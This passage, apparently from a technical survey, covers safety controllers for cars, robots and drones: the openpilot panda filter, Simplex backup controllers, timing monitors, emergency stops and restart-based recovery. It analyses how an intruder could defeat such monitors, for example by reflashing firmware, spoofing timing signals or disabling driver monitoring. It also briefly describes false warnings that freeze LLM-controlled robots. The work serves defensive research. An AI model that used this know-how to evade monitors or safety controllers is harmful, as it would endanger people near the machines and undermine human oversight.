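With the reaction time of 1.5 seconds used earlier for a motorway driver, the car would move

½ × 2.5 m/s² × (1.5 s)² ≈ 2.8 m

before the driver began to correct it. That is too pessimistic for the Camry, whose steering torque needs a second to build up. If the sideways acceleration grows in step with the torque and then stays at 2.5 m/s², the shift after 1.5 seconds is about 1.3 m. But a car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has less than 0.9 m on each side, so even in this milder case it has crossed the line.

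So the limits don't guarantee that an average driver can keep the car in its lane, though a driver with both hands on the wheel would feel the turn begin and might well respond sooner than 1.5 seconds. The limits do keep the manoeuvre modest enough to correct. Tyres on a dry road can deliver 7 m/s² or more, and at that rate the car would move nearly 8 m sideways in 1.5 seconds and might go out of control.

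Some cars also have limits in the steering unit itself, which would still apply if the panda failed. According to *openpilot Safety*, a Toyota's unit does not respond to commands beyond 1,500 in either direction, and a Honda's limits the torque so tightly that no such command can jerk the wheel.

### How comma.ai tests the code

The safety code is small, and comma.ai tests it more strictly than the rest of openpilot. Programs check each proposed change for common mistakes and violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing C in safety-related systems. The compiler treats every warning as an error. Each supported car variant also has its own set of tests, which check that the safety code passes the right messages and blocks the wrong ones.

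comma.ai also tests the tests. In mutation testing, a program inserts deliberate mistakes to see whether the checks notice, and comma.ai does this for its MISRA checks. The tests of the safety logic must run every line of the code at least once. That is a demanding standard, but it does not cover every combination of circumstances. A test can run a line with a torque of 600 and miss a mistake that appears only when the torque changes sign.

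Other tests use real boards. They install the firmware on every current version of the panda, send and receive messages on all its buses, and measure delays. Before each release, comma.ai also tests the system in cars.

All of this is good evidence that the chip follows its rules when openpilot malfunctions, but weaker evidence that it would stop an intruder. Although the Hyundai button tests rule out some tricks an attacker might try, comma.ai's published descriptions include no test in which someone with root access on the main computer tries to get past the panda.

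The standards behind the design have the same emphasis. comma.ai says it follows guidelines from ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of car electronics, and from related documents by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Functional safety here concerns hazards from malfunctions. One NHTSA study applies the first phase of ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centering system. Steering motors normally have to meet ISO 26262's strictest level, ASIL-D, a rating the panda does not have.

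### Does safety depend on the main computer?

comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network or anything else that runs on the EON, openpilot's main computer at the time. Users may change the AI models, controls and sensors as long as they leave the panda code and driver monitoring alone.

The claim is largely right for accidental faults and misled models. If a neural network mistakes a shadow for a lane line and commands a full turn, the panda still makes the torque build up over a second and cuts it off when the driver brakes.

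But driver monitoring is an exception. The first of the three principles in that post is that the driver must always be paying attention, and the program that checks this, using a camera and its own neural network, runs on the EON. An intruder with root access could switch it off, or silence only the alarm, and then wait until the driver looked down at a phone. The panda would still enforce its limits, but those are designed for a driver who is paying attention.

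The other foundation of the claim is that, in a system the driver supervises, "doing nothing is always a safe option". This is a rule about responsibility: the driver must never count on the car to take an action. As a statement about physics, it fails on a bend. A car travelling at 30 m/s around a curve with a radius of 600 m needs a sideways acceleration of

v²/r = (30 m/s)² / 600 m = 1.5 m/s².

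If the steering torque disappears and the car continues roughly straight, it drifts out of the lane at that same rate and reaches the line after about 1.1 seconds, no slower than the Camry at full permitted torque on a straight road. An intruder could therefore do about as much harm by stopping steering commands at the right moment as by steering the car. A message filter can't prevent this because there is no message to block. The same applies to withholding brake commands behind a slowing lorry.

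The built-in systems that openpilot replaces share this weakness. Their makers also rely on the driver to take over, which an attentive driver can usually do.

If the panda is intact, an intruder on the main computer cannot start openpilot while cruise control is off, override the brake pedal, or turn the steering wheel sharply. They can still send any command within the panda's limits. On the Camry, this includes braking at 3.5 m/s², which slows a car from 108 to about 83 km/h in two seconds, perhaps with another car close behind. They can also choose when to act and show the driver a normal screen while doing it.

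An intruder may be able to loosen the limits too. The main computer selects the safety mode, and options such as the accelerator setting also come from outside the panda. The intruder could try a mode meant for a different car. Most modes would probably do nothing on a given car because carmakers use different message formats, but related models can share formats and have different limits. comma.ai's introductions to the panda and opendbc do not describe a lock that fixes the mode once the car is moving.

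### Can the main computer reprogram the panda?

A compromised main computer can probably replace the panda's firmware, and this is the design's most serious weakness against an intruder. openpilot normally updates that firmware from the main computer. The index in *openpilot docs* lists part of the panda's software library that communicates with the chip's bootloader, the small program that loads new firmware, over a direct electrical link called SPI. Updating the firmware this way lets comma.ai add cars, correct its safety code, and rescue a board after a failed update without asking the owner to open the case.

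A signature check could keep out an intruder's firmware. The chip would install only programs that comma.ai has cryptographically signed with a secret key that is not stored on the device. *Welcome to panda* does not mention such a check, but there may still be one. Even if comma.ai's own loader checks signatures, that may not be enough. Microcontrollers of this family come from the factory with a second bootloader in permanent memory, which can install a new program without checking who wrote it unless the board's maker locks it. If the main computer can start that bootloader, comma.ai's check does not run.

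comma.ai does have rules for people who change the safety code. Under *Safety*, a modified version of openpilot that touches it must keep the full set of tests, pass all of them, and give up the openpilot trademark. Versions that weaken driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation get their developers and users banned from the company's servers. The rules give honest developers a good reason to be careful, but an intruder has no use for the trademark.

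Nobody appears to have published an attack that reprograms a panda from a compromised openpilot device, but researchers have done this to comparable chips in production cars, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

An intruder who succeeded would remove all the panda's limits at once. The brake pedal would still work, because it connects to the brakes without going through the panda, and the steering unit would still enforce its own limits on ordinary driver-assistance messages. But the allow-list would no longer block messages like the ones that nearly flipped the Prius.

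A simple fix is to add a switch to the board that someone has to press before the chip accepts new firmware. Owners would then have to press it for every update, and some never would, which would leave known mistakes in their cars' safety code. This is a minor drawback for a chip whose program hardly ever changes, such as one that caps a delivery robot's speed. It would be a much bigger problem for comma.ai, because openpilot adds cars and adjusts limits all the time.

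## Switching to a simple backup controller

A command filter can't steer or balance a machine whose main computer has failed, so the Simplex architecture adds a second, simpler controller that can run the machine by itself. This backup usually performs worse than the AI, but it only has to keep the machine out of danger.

A Simplex system has four parts:

- The complex controller runs the machine most of the time. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
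- The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly. It may do no more than brake, hover or stand still.
- The monitor checks whether the machine is about to leave its safety envelope, the set of states from which the backup controller can still prevent harm.
- The switch connects one of the two controllers to the actuators.

The monitor, the switch and the backup controller together form the safety controller. They repeat the same steps many times a second:

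1. Read the sensors.
2. Predict the machine's state one step ahead if it follows the complex controller's command.
3. If that state lies inside the envelope, pass the command on.
4. If it does not, send the backup controller's command instead.

A command that passes the check leads to another state inside the envelope, from which the backup controller can still keep the machine safe. The same reasoning applies at every later step. This proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so it covers a crashed program, a misled neural network and an intruder. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when they update the AI. The proof does assume accurate sensors, a good prediction and a safety controller that nobody has tampered with.

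### From safe upgrades to separate hardware

Simplex began as a way to update factory software without stopping production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a better way to run a plant. The plant never adopted it, because the last change to the control program had halted production.

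The usual protection against computer failure was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's answer. This made upgrades harder. If engineers upgraded one computer out of three, the other two outvoted it, however good the new version was. If they upgraded two and the new version had a bug, its faulty output won the vote. Sha and his colleagues therefore allowed the controllers' outputs to differ, as long as the machine being controlled stayed within agreed limits.

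Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. A personal computer controlled the pendulum, and audience members could rewrite the control program while it ran, inserting any bug they liked. Sha and colleagues said these changes could improve the control but never make it worse.

That version tolerated only bugs in the control program. The backup controller could be an ordinary process with extra privileges, and the operating system protected it by giving it separate memory and a higher priority. An intruder with root access can override both protections or kill the process.

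A larger version used three computers, one to control the pendulum and two to monitor it. If the two monitoring computers agreed that the pendulum had broken the limits, one of them took over within two sampling periods of the violation becoming detectable (40 milliseconds at 50 samples a second). Sha and his colleagues wrote that even a malicious user with root privileges on one computer could not degrade the control. This was an unusually early answer to a hostile operating system, but it covered only attacks confined to one computer, which is a lot to assume if all three run the same operating system.

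Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

System-Level Simplex moved the backup controller to separate hardware. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) observed that even formally verified protection inside the application leaves the machine exposed to errors in the operating system, the middleware and the processor. Such errors can prevent even a perfect backup controller from running.

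Bak and colleagues moved the monitor, the switch and the backup controller off the main processor. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) reports that they put these trusted parts on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure for a particular job. Bak and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into a pendulum's control software and operating system, and the design withstood them. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker.

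*Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) describes an industrial case study that used model checking, which searches a model's possible states for violations, to help create and verify the switching logic. Software then turned that logic into a circuit description.

Fault tests do not show that a design can withstand an intruder, but a backup controller on a separate chip that the main computer can't reconfigure keeps running when an attacker takes over the main operating system. Nesti and colleagues later tried a cheaper arrangement on a pendulum and a rover, with the main and backup controllers in separate partitions of one processor.

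### When to switch

The safety envelope is smaller than the set of states that break no rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

Engineers often define the envelope with a Lyapunov function, a number V that behaves rather like stored energy. It is zero when the machine is at rest where it should be, positive everywhere else, and never rises while the backup controller is in charge. A common choice is

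V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c.

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the machine's state. For the pendulum, it contains the cart's position and speed and the rod's angle and rate of turn. P is a table of weights, and xᵀPx multiplies out to a weighted sum of the squares and products of those numbers. The constant c sets the edge of the envelope, which is an ellipse if x has two numbers. Since V cannot rise under the backup controller, a machine that starts inside the ellipse stays inside. The switching rule is then

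- u = u_complex, if V(x_next) ≤ c
- u = u_backup, otherwise,

where u is the command that reaches the actuators and x_next is the state that the complex controller's command would produce.

Hobbs and colleagues work through a small case. An object has position x₁ and speed x₂, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The backup controller accelerates it by −x₁ − x₂, which acts like a spring with a damper. For this controller they give

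V(x) = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², with c = 1.

The position changes at the rate x₂ and the speed at the rate −x₁ − x₂. Putting these into the derivative of V makes the mixed terms cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −0.2x₁² − 2x₂².

This can never be positive, so V never rises. The ellipse also fits inside the limits, since it reaches only about 0.92 in position and 0.96 in speed.

At a position of 0.6 and a speed of 0.4, V is 0.66, and the complex controller can stay in charge. At a position of 0.9 and a speed of 0.9, V is 2.03. The object has not yet broken a limit, but it is 0.1 from the edge and would need more than 0.2 to stop. A working monitor would have switched to the backup controller well before this point.

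The size of the envelope also depends on actuator strength. Inside this ellipse, the backup controller commands an acceleration of up to 1.27. If the motor can deliver only 1, one safe remedy is to lower c to 0.62, which keeps every command within the motor's limit but makes the envelope 38% smaller.

### A robot that speeds up towards a wall

A designer who has only faults in mind might assume that a failed computer keeps sending its last command. An intruder can do worse. Suppose a robot is heading for a wall at speed v when an intruder orders full acceleration, a. The monitor notices and applies the brakes after a delay T, and the robot then slows at a constant rate b. During the delay, the robot covers

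vT + ½aT²

and its speed rises to v + aT. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + aT)²/(2b), so the distance the robot needs is

d = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b).

With v = 2 m/s, T = 0.1 s and a = b = 2 m/s², this gives

d = 0.2 + 0.01 + 2.2²/4 = 1.42 m.

If the faulty computer merely held the speed at 2 m/s, the robot would need 0.2 + 2²/4 = 1.2 m. A monitor designed for that case would leave the robot 22 cm short, and it would hit the wall while still moving. The gap grows quickly with the delay:

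| Delay T | Braking b | Speed held | Intruder accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 1.20 m | 1.42 m |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.00 m | 3.50 m |
| 0.1 s | 1 m/s² (slippery floor) | 2.20 m | 2.63 m |

T has to include all the time between the hostile command and effective braking: the wait for the next sensor reading, the calculation and the response of the brakes. The braking rate has to be the lowest for any conditions the robot will meet, since an intruder can wait until the floor is wet to attack.

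A separate speed cap works well with a backup controller because it reduces the required distance. If a safety microcontroller already holds the robot to 2 m/s, the intruder cannot accelerate it beyond that, and the required distance returns to 1.2 m on a dry floor.

### Watching the clock

A monitor that tracks only the machine's movements cannot react until something starts to go wrong physically. S3A (Secure System Simplex Architecture) adds an earlier warning by timing the control program. Simple control code takes almost the same time on every round, so extra instructions from an intruder should make a round take longer than usual.

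Mohan and colleagues tested this on another inverted pendulum. A Linux computer ran the complex controller 50 times a second, while an FPGA held the monitor, the switch and the backup controller. The sensors and the motor connected to the FPGA through a small microcontroller board, so the Linux computer had to send its motor commands to the FPGA, which could replace them.

The Linux computer signaled to the FPGA when each round of control began and ended. It also sent regular messages while idle, because an intruder could otherwise leave the control program alone and act undetected between rounds. A normal round took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds (millionths of a second). The FPGA switched to the backup controller if a round took less than 4.6 or more than 5.7 microseconds, or was out of order.

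The team imitated an intruder by adding a loop of arithmetic to the control program. Even the shortest loop pushed the program's running time outside its normal range. The FPGA could detect an overdue message within 5.7 microseconds of the start of a round. The 0.6 microseconds that the paper's abstract gives as the detection time is actually the smallest change in running time that the system could detect.

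For comparison, the team switched the motor to full voltage in the direction that would topple the rod fastest and monitored only the pendulum's movement. Detection took five rounds, or 100 milliseconds. One table in the paper lists 10 milliseconds, but five rounds at 50 per second take 100. The timing check was therefore about 17,500 times faster.

In the wall example, a delay close to zero would cut the required distance from 1.42 m to about 1 m. Shrinking the envelope to match would be rash, because if an intruder fools the timing check, only the slower physical check remains, and it still needs the full 1.42 m. The timing check is therefore more useful as an early alarm.

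The Linux computer itself sends the timing messages, so an intruder with root access could try to fool the timing check by sending them at the expected moments. Mohan and colleagues recognize a similar danger for a monitor that counts instructions, and suggest letting the trusted hardware read the processor's counter directly. An intruder might also change only a number, such as the cart's target position, which need not change the running time. The experiment tested neither attack, since its "malicious code" was a harmless loop.

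The method also needs software whose running time varies very little. The team turned off interrupts while the control program ran, reserved one processor core for the program and shut down the neighboring core. Even so, traffic on the computer's internal connections occasionally made a round take much longer, which the FPGA would presumably have treated as an attack. A neural network would be far harder to monitor because its running time can vary widely. S3A probably suits a drone's autopilot better than the computer that runs its AI.

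Software updates are another difficulty. Mohan and colleagues assume that engineers rarely change the control software and never do it remotely. But many robots and cars receive remote updates, and each update could change the software's normal timing.

If the timing check fails, the physical check remains, but it covers only the dangers its designers listed. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, drove some industrial motors at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when their normal range was 807 to 1,210. A Simplex monitor without a rule about motor frequency would have let those commands through.

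### Cautious envelopes and many joints

Engineers have to allow for uncertainty about the floor, the load and the sensors, and each allowance makes the envelope smaller. The robot in the wall example had to slow to about 1 m/s to come within half a metre of a shelf. If its designers assumed a slippery floor, it would have to slow to 0.7 m/s, even on the many days when the floor was dry. In a crowded warehouse that could waste a lot of working time, and a manager may be tempted to have the protection loosened.

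Near the edge of the envelope, control can also jump back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Optimization-based safety filters avoid much of this by changing a command only as much as necessary.

A designer can also make the backup controller keep control until a release condition is met, such as a reset by a person. Hobbs and colleagues call this a latched design. It seems the better choice against an intruder, who will still be on the main computer after the machine has steadied. The drawback is that one brief hostile command can put the machine out of service until somebody resets it.

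For machines with many joints, the main obstacle may be computing the envelope at all. One direct method divides each number in the state into steps and checks every combination. With ten steps each, the pendulum's four numbers give 10⁴, or 10,000, combinations. A robot with 20 joints has 20 angles and 20 speeds, which give 10⁴⁰ combinations, not counting the position of its body or which foot is on the ground. Other methods don't check every combination, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that they also generally scale poorly and may find an envelope much smaller than the true one.

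The safety controller can instead run one simulation at each step, rather than mapping every possible state in advance. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted next state and checks that the machine would stay within its limits and end in a safe state, such as at rest. However, small errors in the model grow as the simulation gets longer, and the simulator becomes part of the trusted computing base. Designers also have to decide what counts as a safe end to the manoeuvre, which is much less obvious for a walking robot than for one on wheels.

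### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses this kind of simulation and has saved lives. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

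In this case, the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over. The F-16 has only one backup manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. Engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots already knew it from training.

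The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they decided that Auto GCAS should take over with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. A robot's designers could measure when experienced operators step in and set the backup controller to take over slightly later, which would probably prevent many nuisance stops.

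Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. The saves are stronger evidence than the 98% figure because each one is an actual flight.

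Militaries are still adding the system to more aircraft. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel's F-16s will also get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

None of this shows how well Auto GCAS would work against an intruder, because an unconscious pilot does not try to defeat the backup controller. The system also has features that make sense for pilots but would be dangerous on a hacked robot. The pilot can turn it off or interrupt a recovery, and it does not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. If a robot's main computer could turn off the protection, or falsely report a landing or a failed sensor,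 an intruder could disable the protection without attacking the safety controller. The safety controller would have to check for such conditions with its own sensors, and the off switch would have to be physical.

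## Stopping, landing or staying upright

After a safety controller takes over, it has to bring the machine to a safe state. How hard that is depends mainly on what happens when the motors lose power. A factory arm can lock its joints and stay where it is, but a drone falls. The more a machine has to do to stay safe, the more hardware and software the safety controller needs, and an intruder must not be able to reach any of it.

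### Stopping without the main computer

An emergency stop lets a person halt a dangerous machine, usually by pressing a red button. The classic design uses no software. Current flows through the button's closed contacts to an electromagnet, which holds a heavy switch called a contactor shut against a spring. The motors get their power through the contactor. Pressing the button or cutting a wire breaks the circuit, so the magnet releases the contactor and the spring opens it, disconnecting the motors. A safety controller can also break this circuit with its own relay, and no message from the main computer can close it again.

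Designers often put two contactors in series, so that one can still cut the power if the other's contacts weld together. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a study from Siemens, cites a reference design whose pair of contactors has 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 79,000 years. That figure covers only random failures. The design also has a programmable safety computer between the stop button and the contactors, and an attacker might try to reprogram that computer.

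Many motor drives also offer safe torque off. The drive stays switched on, but a separate input blocks the electrical pulses that turn the motor, so the motor produces no torque whatever the main computer commands. Safe torque off does not brake the motor, so a spinning wheel coasts and a raised arm without brakes drops.

The standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories, which *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains for robot arms:

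- Category 0 removes power at once.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine slows down and removes it at standstill.
- Category 2 also slows the machine under power, but leaves the power on and monitors that the machine stays still.

A category 1 stop is smoother, but a computer has to slow the machine. If that is the main computer, an intruder can ignore the request to stop. The safety controller therefore needs a timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, whether or not the machine has slowed. An arm moving at 1 m/s could travel half a metre in that time, or more if the intruder speeds it up. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, so whatever keeps the machine stationary has to remain trustworthy for as long as the stop lasts.

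### Arms, cars and drones

Industrial arms are relatively easy to stop safely. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remote-controlled robot with two emergency stops. One makes the arm motors hold their position. The other disconnects the battery, which shuts down everything, including the control computer, and mechanical brakes then hold each arm joint in place. An intruder on the control computer might bypass the first stop, but not the second.

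A car can also stop, but it has to stay on the road while it does. From 30 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² takes 10 seconds and 150 m. If the car braked in a straight line on the earlier 600 m bend, it would end up about 18 m outside the curve. The backup controller therefore has to steer while braking, so it needs to know where the road goes. If the main computer supplies the lane position, an intruder can falsify it. The backup could have its own camera and lane-finding program, but these would add a lot to the trusted computing base. Alternatively, the main computer could keep sending it a short stopping path to store for emergencies. That works if the main computer crashes, but if an intruder might control it, the safety controller would have to check each path with its own sensors before accepting it.

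A multirotor drone can't safely switch off in the air. If its motors stopped 50 m up, it would hit the ground about 3 seconds later at roughly 110 km/h. Descending from there at 2 m/s takes 25 seconds, and something has to keep the drone level throughout. The autopilot already does this, so it is a natural safety controller if the main computer can't reprogram it. Gyroscopes and accelerometers are enough to keep the drone level, but not to stop it drifting. In a 5 m/s wind, it could drift 125 m on the way down, perhaps onto a road. To land in a chosen place, the drone also needs a trustworthy position estimate and enough charge to get there.

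### When a humanoid loses power

Machine safety standards generally assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. A walking robot falls over instead, and Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. If a stiff, uniform body of height L topples about its foot, its top hits the ground at

v = √(3gL).

When a robot 1.3 m tall, about the height of a G1, topples over, the top of its body hits the ground at 6.2 m/s. Crouching to 0.7 m first reduces that speed to 4.5 m/s and cuts the energy of the fall by nearly half, but the robot has to keep its balance while it crouches.

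Stopping upright is difficult because a robot with one foot in the air usually has to put it down first, and braking too hard can tip the robot over. Ding and colleagues built a safety system around a G1 robot that carried small cubes along a conveyor. When someone pressed the emergency stop or walked through a light curtain (a row of light beams across the open side of the work area), a safety computer sent the robot a wireless stop message. The robot also had to stop if the connection failed. The team interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

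The team puts the worst-case reaction to an intrusion at about 1.1 seconds, including up to 1 second for the robot to stop. The standard for placing light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so a person could cover nearly 1.8 m before the robot stopped. The work area measured only 3 m by 1.5 m.

An intruder with root access to the G1's Linux computer could defeat this system. The stop message goes to a program on that computer, which then sends a halt request to the balance controller. The intruder could discard the message, and there is no contactor as a backup. Ding and colleagues describe this last link as uncertified and don't claim that it would withstand an intruder. They cautiously compare the standing halt to a category 1 stop. Category 2 seems a better fit, since the robot needs power to remain standing. IEC 60204-1 does not accept category 2 for an emergency stop.

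Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that, up to its third generation, the company's humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit fell over if communication with the controller failed. Later versions have an onboard safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer, and can make a category 1 stop even when communication is lost. Agility announced on Business Wire that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability levels. Even so, Digit works behind barriers whenever its movement or balance could endanger employees. Agility wants its next model to work near people without barriers, and is helping to write a safety standard for robots that balance.

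According to Agility Robotics, the PLC can step in when the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The company does not say which computer keeps Digit balanced while it slows down. If the main computer does, an intruder could make the robot fall during the stop, and only the barriers would protect people. Other makers may be no more advanced. Tech Briefs reports that Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told a trade-show audience that the industry lacked even a basic red button for stopping a humanoid.

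Researchers are trying to make the stop itself more dependable. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a neural network that predicts whether the backup controller can still stop the robot safely, so that the backup can take over in time. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a controlled fall for cases where an upright stop is no longer realistic, such as during a fast run or when both feet are off the ground. In simulation, its stop controller brought a G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. That is a good result for accidental faults, but the controller failed from the other 6,500 or so, and an intruder can drive the robot into one of those states before the backup takes over.

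A humanoid's trusted part therefore has to include a balance program, a processor fast enough to run it, the motion and joint sensors, and every joint drive. A cheaper compromise might be a small safety chip that can command the joint drives to bend the knees and resist movement, much like the G1's damping mode. The robot could still fall, but from a lower height, and the trusted part would not need to balance it.

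### Restarting from a clean copy

Even when the machine is safe, the intruder is still on the main computer. Restarting it from a clean copy of its software removes the intruder's changes, provided that the copy is in storage the main computer cannot write to. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, turned this into a protection in its own right. Their design restarts the computer again and again, without waiting for signs of an attack. It relies on inertia, because even an intruder with full control needs some time to crash a machine. Each cycle has five steps:

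1. A timer on a separate microcontroller restarts the computer.
2. The computer loads its software from read-only storage and keeps its network connections closed.
3. A simple safety controller steadies the machine. Meanwhile, another program calculates the safety window, the time for which the machine would stay recoverable even under an intruder's worst commands.
4. That program sets the timer for the next restart. The timer accepts one setting per cycle and ignores any others.
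5. The computer opens its network connections and resumes normal work.

The timing has to satisfy

t_run + t_restart < λ(x),

where t_run is how long the normal software runs, t_restart is how long a restart takes, and λ(x) is the safety window in the machine's current state x. The restart time counts because the actuators keep carrying out the last command they received, which may have come from the intruder. When the window ends, the safety controller must still be able to save the machine.

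The team tested the design on a two-motor laboratory model of a helicopter and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 °C. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, report these figures:

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safety window | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Restart time | 0.39 s | 0.39 s |
| Longest run between restarts | 0.84 s | about 1 h 44 min |
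| Average share of time for normal work | 51.2% | 99.9% |

In the harshest helicopter test, a hostile program took over and switched off the motors each time normal work resumed. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it made no progress because it spent most of its time restarting and recovering.

Another version puts the safety controller in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. Switching to it takes less than 12 microseconds, and the helicopter's share of normal work rose to 85.1%. But an intruder stays on the computer until the next full restart, which this version performs only occasionally, at random.

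The helicopter's computer ran a small real-time operating system, but a main computer with Linux and several AI models can easily take tens of seconds to start. *FIRED* (2017), which also studied frequent restarts, reported about 1.5 seconds even for the PX4 drone autopilot. A humanoid would have fallen by then, so such machines need a separate safety controller to fly or balance them while the main computer restarts. The restart can then take longer than the safety window, as long as it finishes while the backup can still keep the machine safe. On a drone, the battery may allow several minutes.

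Some car computers restart much faster. *Verifying Safety for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems via Reactive Software Restart* (Niu, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) cites about 20 milliseconds for one engine controller. A car at 30 m/s travels 60 cm in that time. The paper proposes restarting only after the software crashes, which interrupts normal work less often. This works only if the software crashes soon after an intruder gets in, which a careful intruder will try to prevent.

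A restart does not repair the flaw that let the intruder in. Abdi and colleagues vary the order in which tasks start and run after each restart, which makes the same attack harder to repeat but does not rule it out. Updating the clean copy in their design requires physical access to the machine, which keeps intruders from altering the copy but makes it inconvenient to patch the new Linux flaws that researchers find every month.

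### Handing control back

The safety controller also needs a rule for when to return control. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming framework for robots with rules for switching to the backup and for switching back. A monitor checks the machine once every Δ seconds. It switches to the backup if any commands could make the machine unsafe within 2Δ. Looking two periods ahead gives the backup at least one chance to act. The monitor returns control only when the machine reaches a smaller set of "safer" states, from which no commands could make it unsafe within 2Δ.

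For a drone's battery, the backup takes over and lands when

b − c < L,

where b is the remaining charge, c is the most the drone could use in 2Δ, and L is the charge it needs to land from its greatest height. If L is 10% and c is 2%, the drone lands once its charge falls below 12%. It gets control back only above 85%, since otherwise it could take off again with barely more charge than it had when it landed.

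In 104 hours of simulated flight, the backup controllers averted 109 potential failures, and the untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time. On a short course, the protected drone took 14 seconds. The untrusted controller alone took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles, and the backup alone took 24. The drone still crashed 34 times in the 104-hour simulation. Each time, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the backup controller did not run soon enough. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. On an ordinary operating system, an intruder with root access could cause the same delay deliberately.

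SOTER's rules are designed for bugs, so they consider only the machine's physical state. After an attack, the main computer should also have restarted from a clean copy before it regains control. The safety controller should trigger that restart itself, because a message confirming the restart could be false. Ding and colleagues use a latched stop, which keeps their G1 still until an operator clears the cause and confirms the reset.

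### Forcing a stop on purpose

A latched stop lets one hostile command put a machine out of service, and this drawback is more serious when an intruder can reach a whole fleet. If 200 warehouse robots each need a ten-minute visit from the same technician, getting them all running again takes about 33 hours. The delay can also be dangerous in itself. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that disabling a robot at a critical time can matter as much as making it do something hazardous.

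An attacker with root access can already halt the machine by shutting down the main computer. A fallback that stops it safely gives this attacker little new power, and at least the stop is safe. This argument is weaker if an attacker can trigger the fallback without root access. In the simulations of *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), an attacker froze the clock of a vehicle's safety board. The board could no longer check whether its sensor data were recent, so it blocked every command and grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. Spoken or written warnings can be enough to stop a robot controlled by a language model. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), false safety warnings made simulated robots freeze, call a human or keep waiting, and no instruction added to the model's prompt reliably separated false warnings from real ones.

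A stop can also give an attacker a new way in. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) modelled a chemical plant and found a route to a critical failure that existed only because of the plant's response to an earlier fault. Such responses may include opening diagnostic connections or entering a maintenance mode. A robot that opens a remote service connection whenever it stops could have the same weakness.

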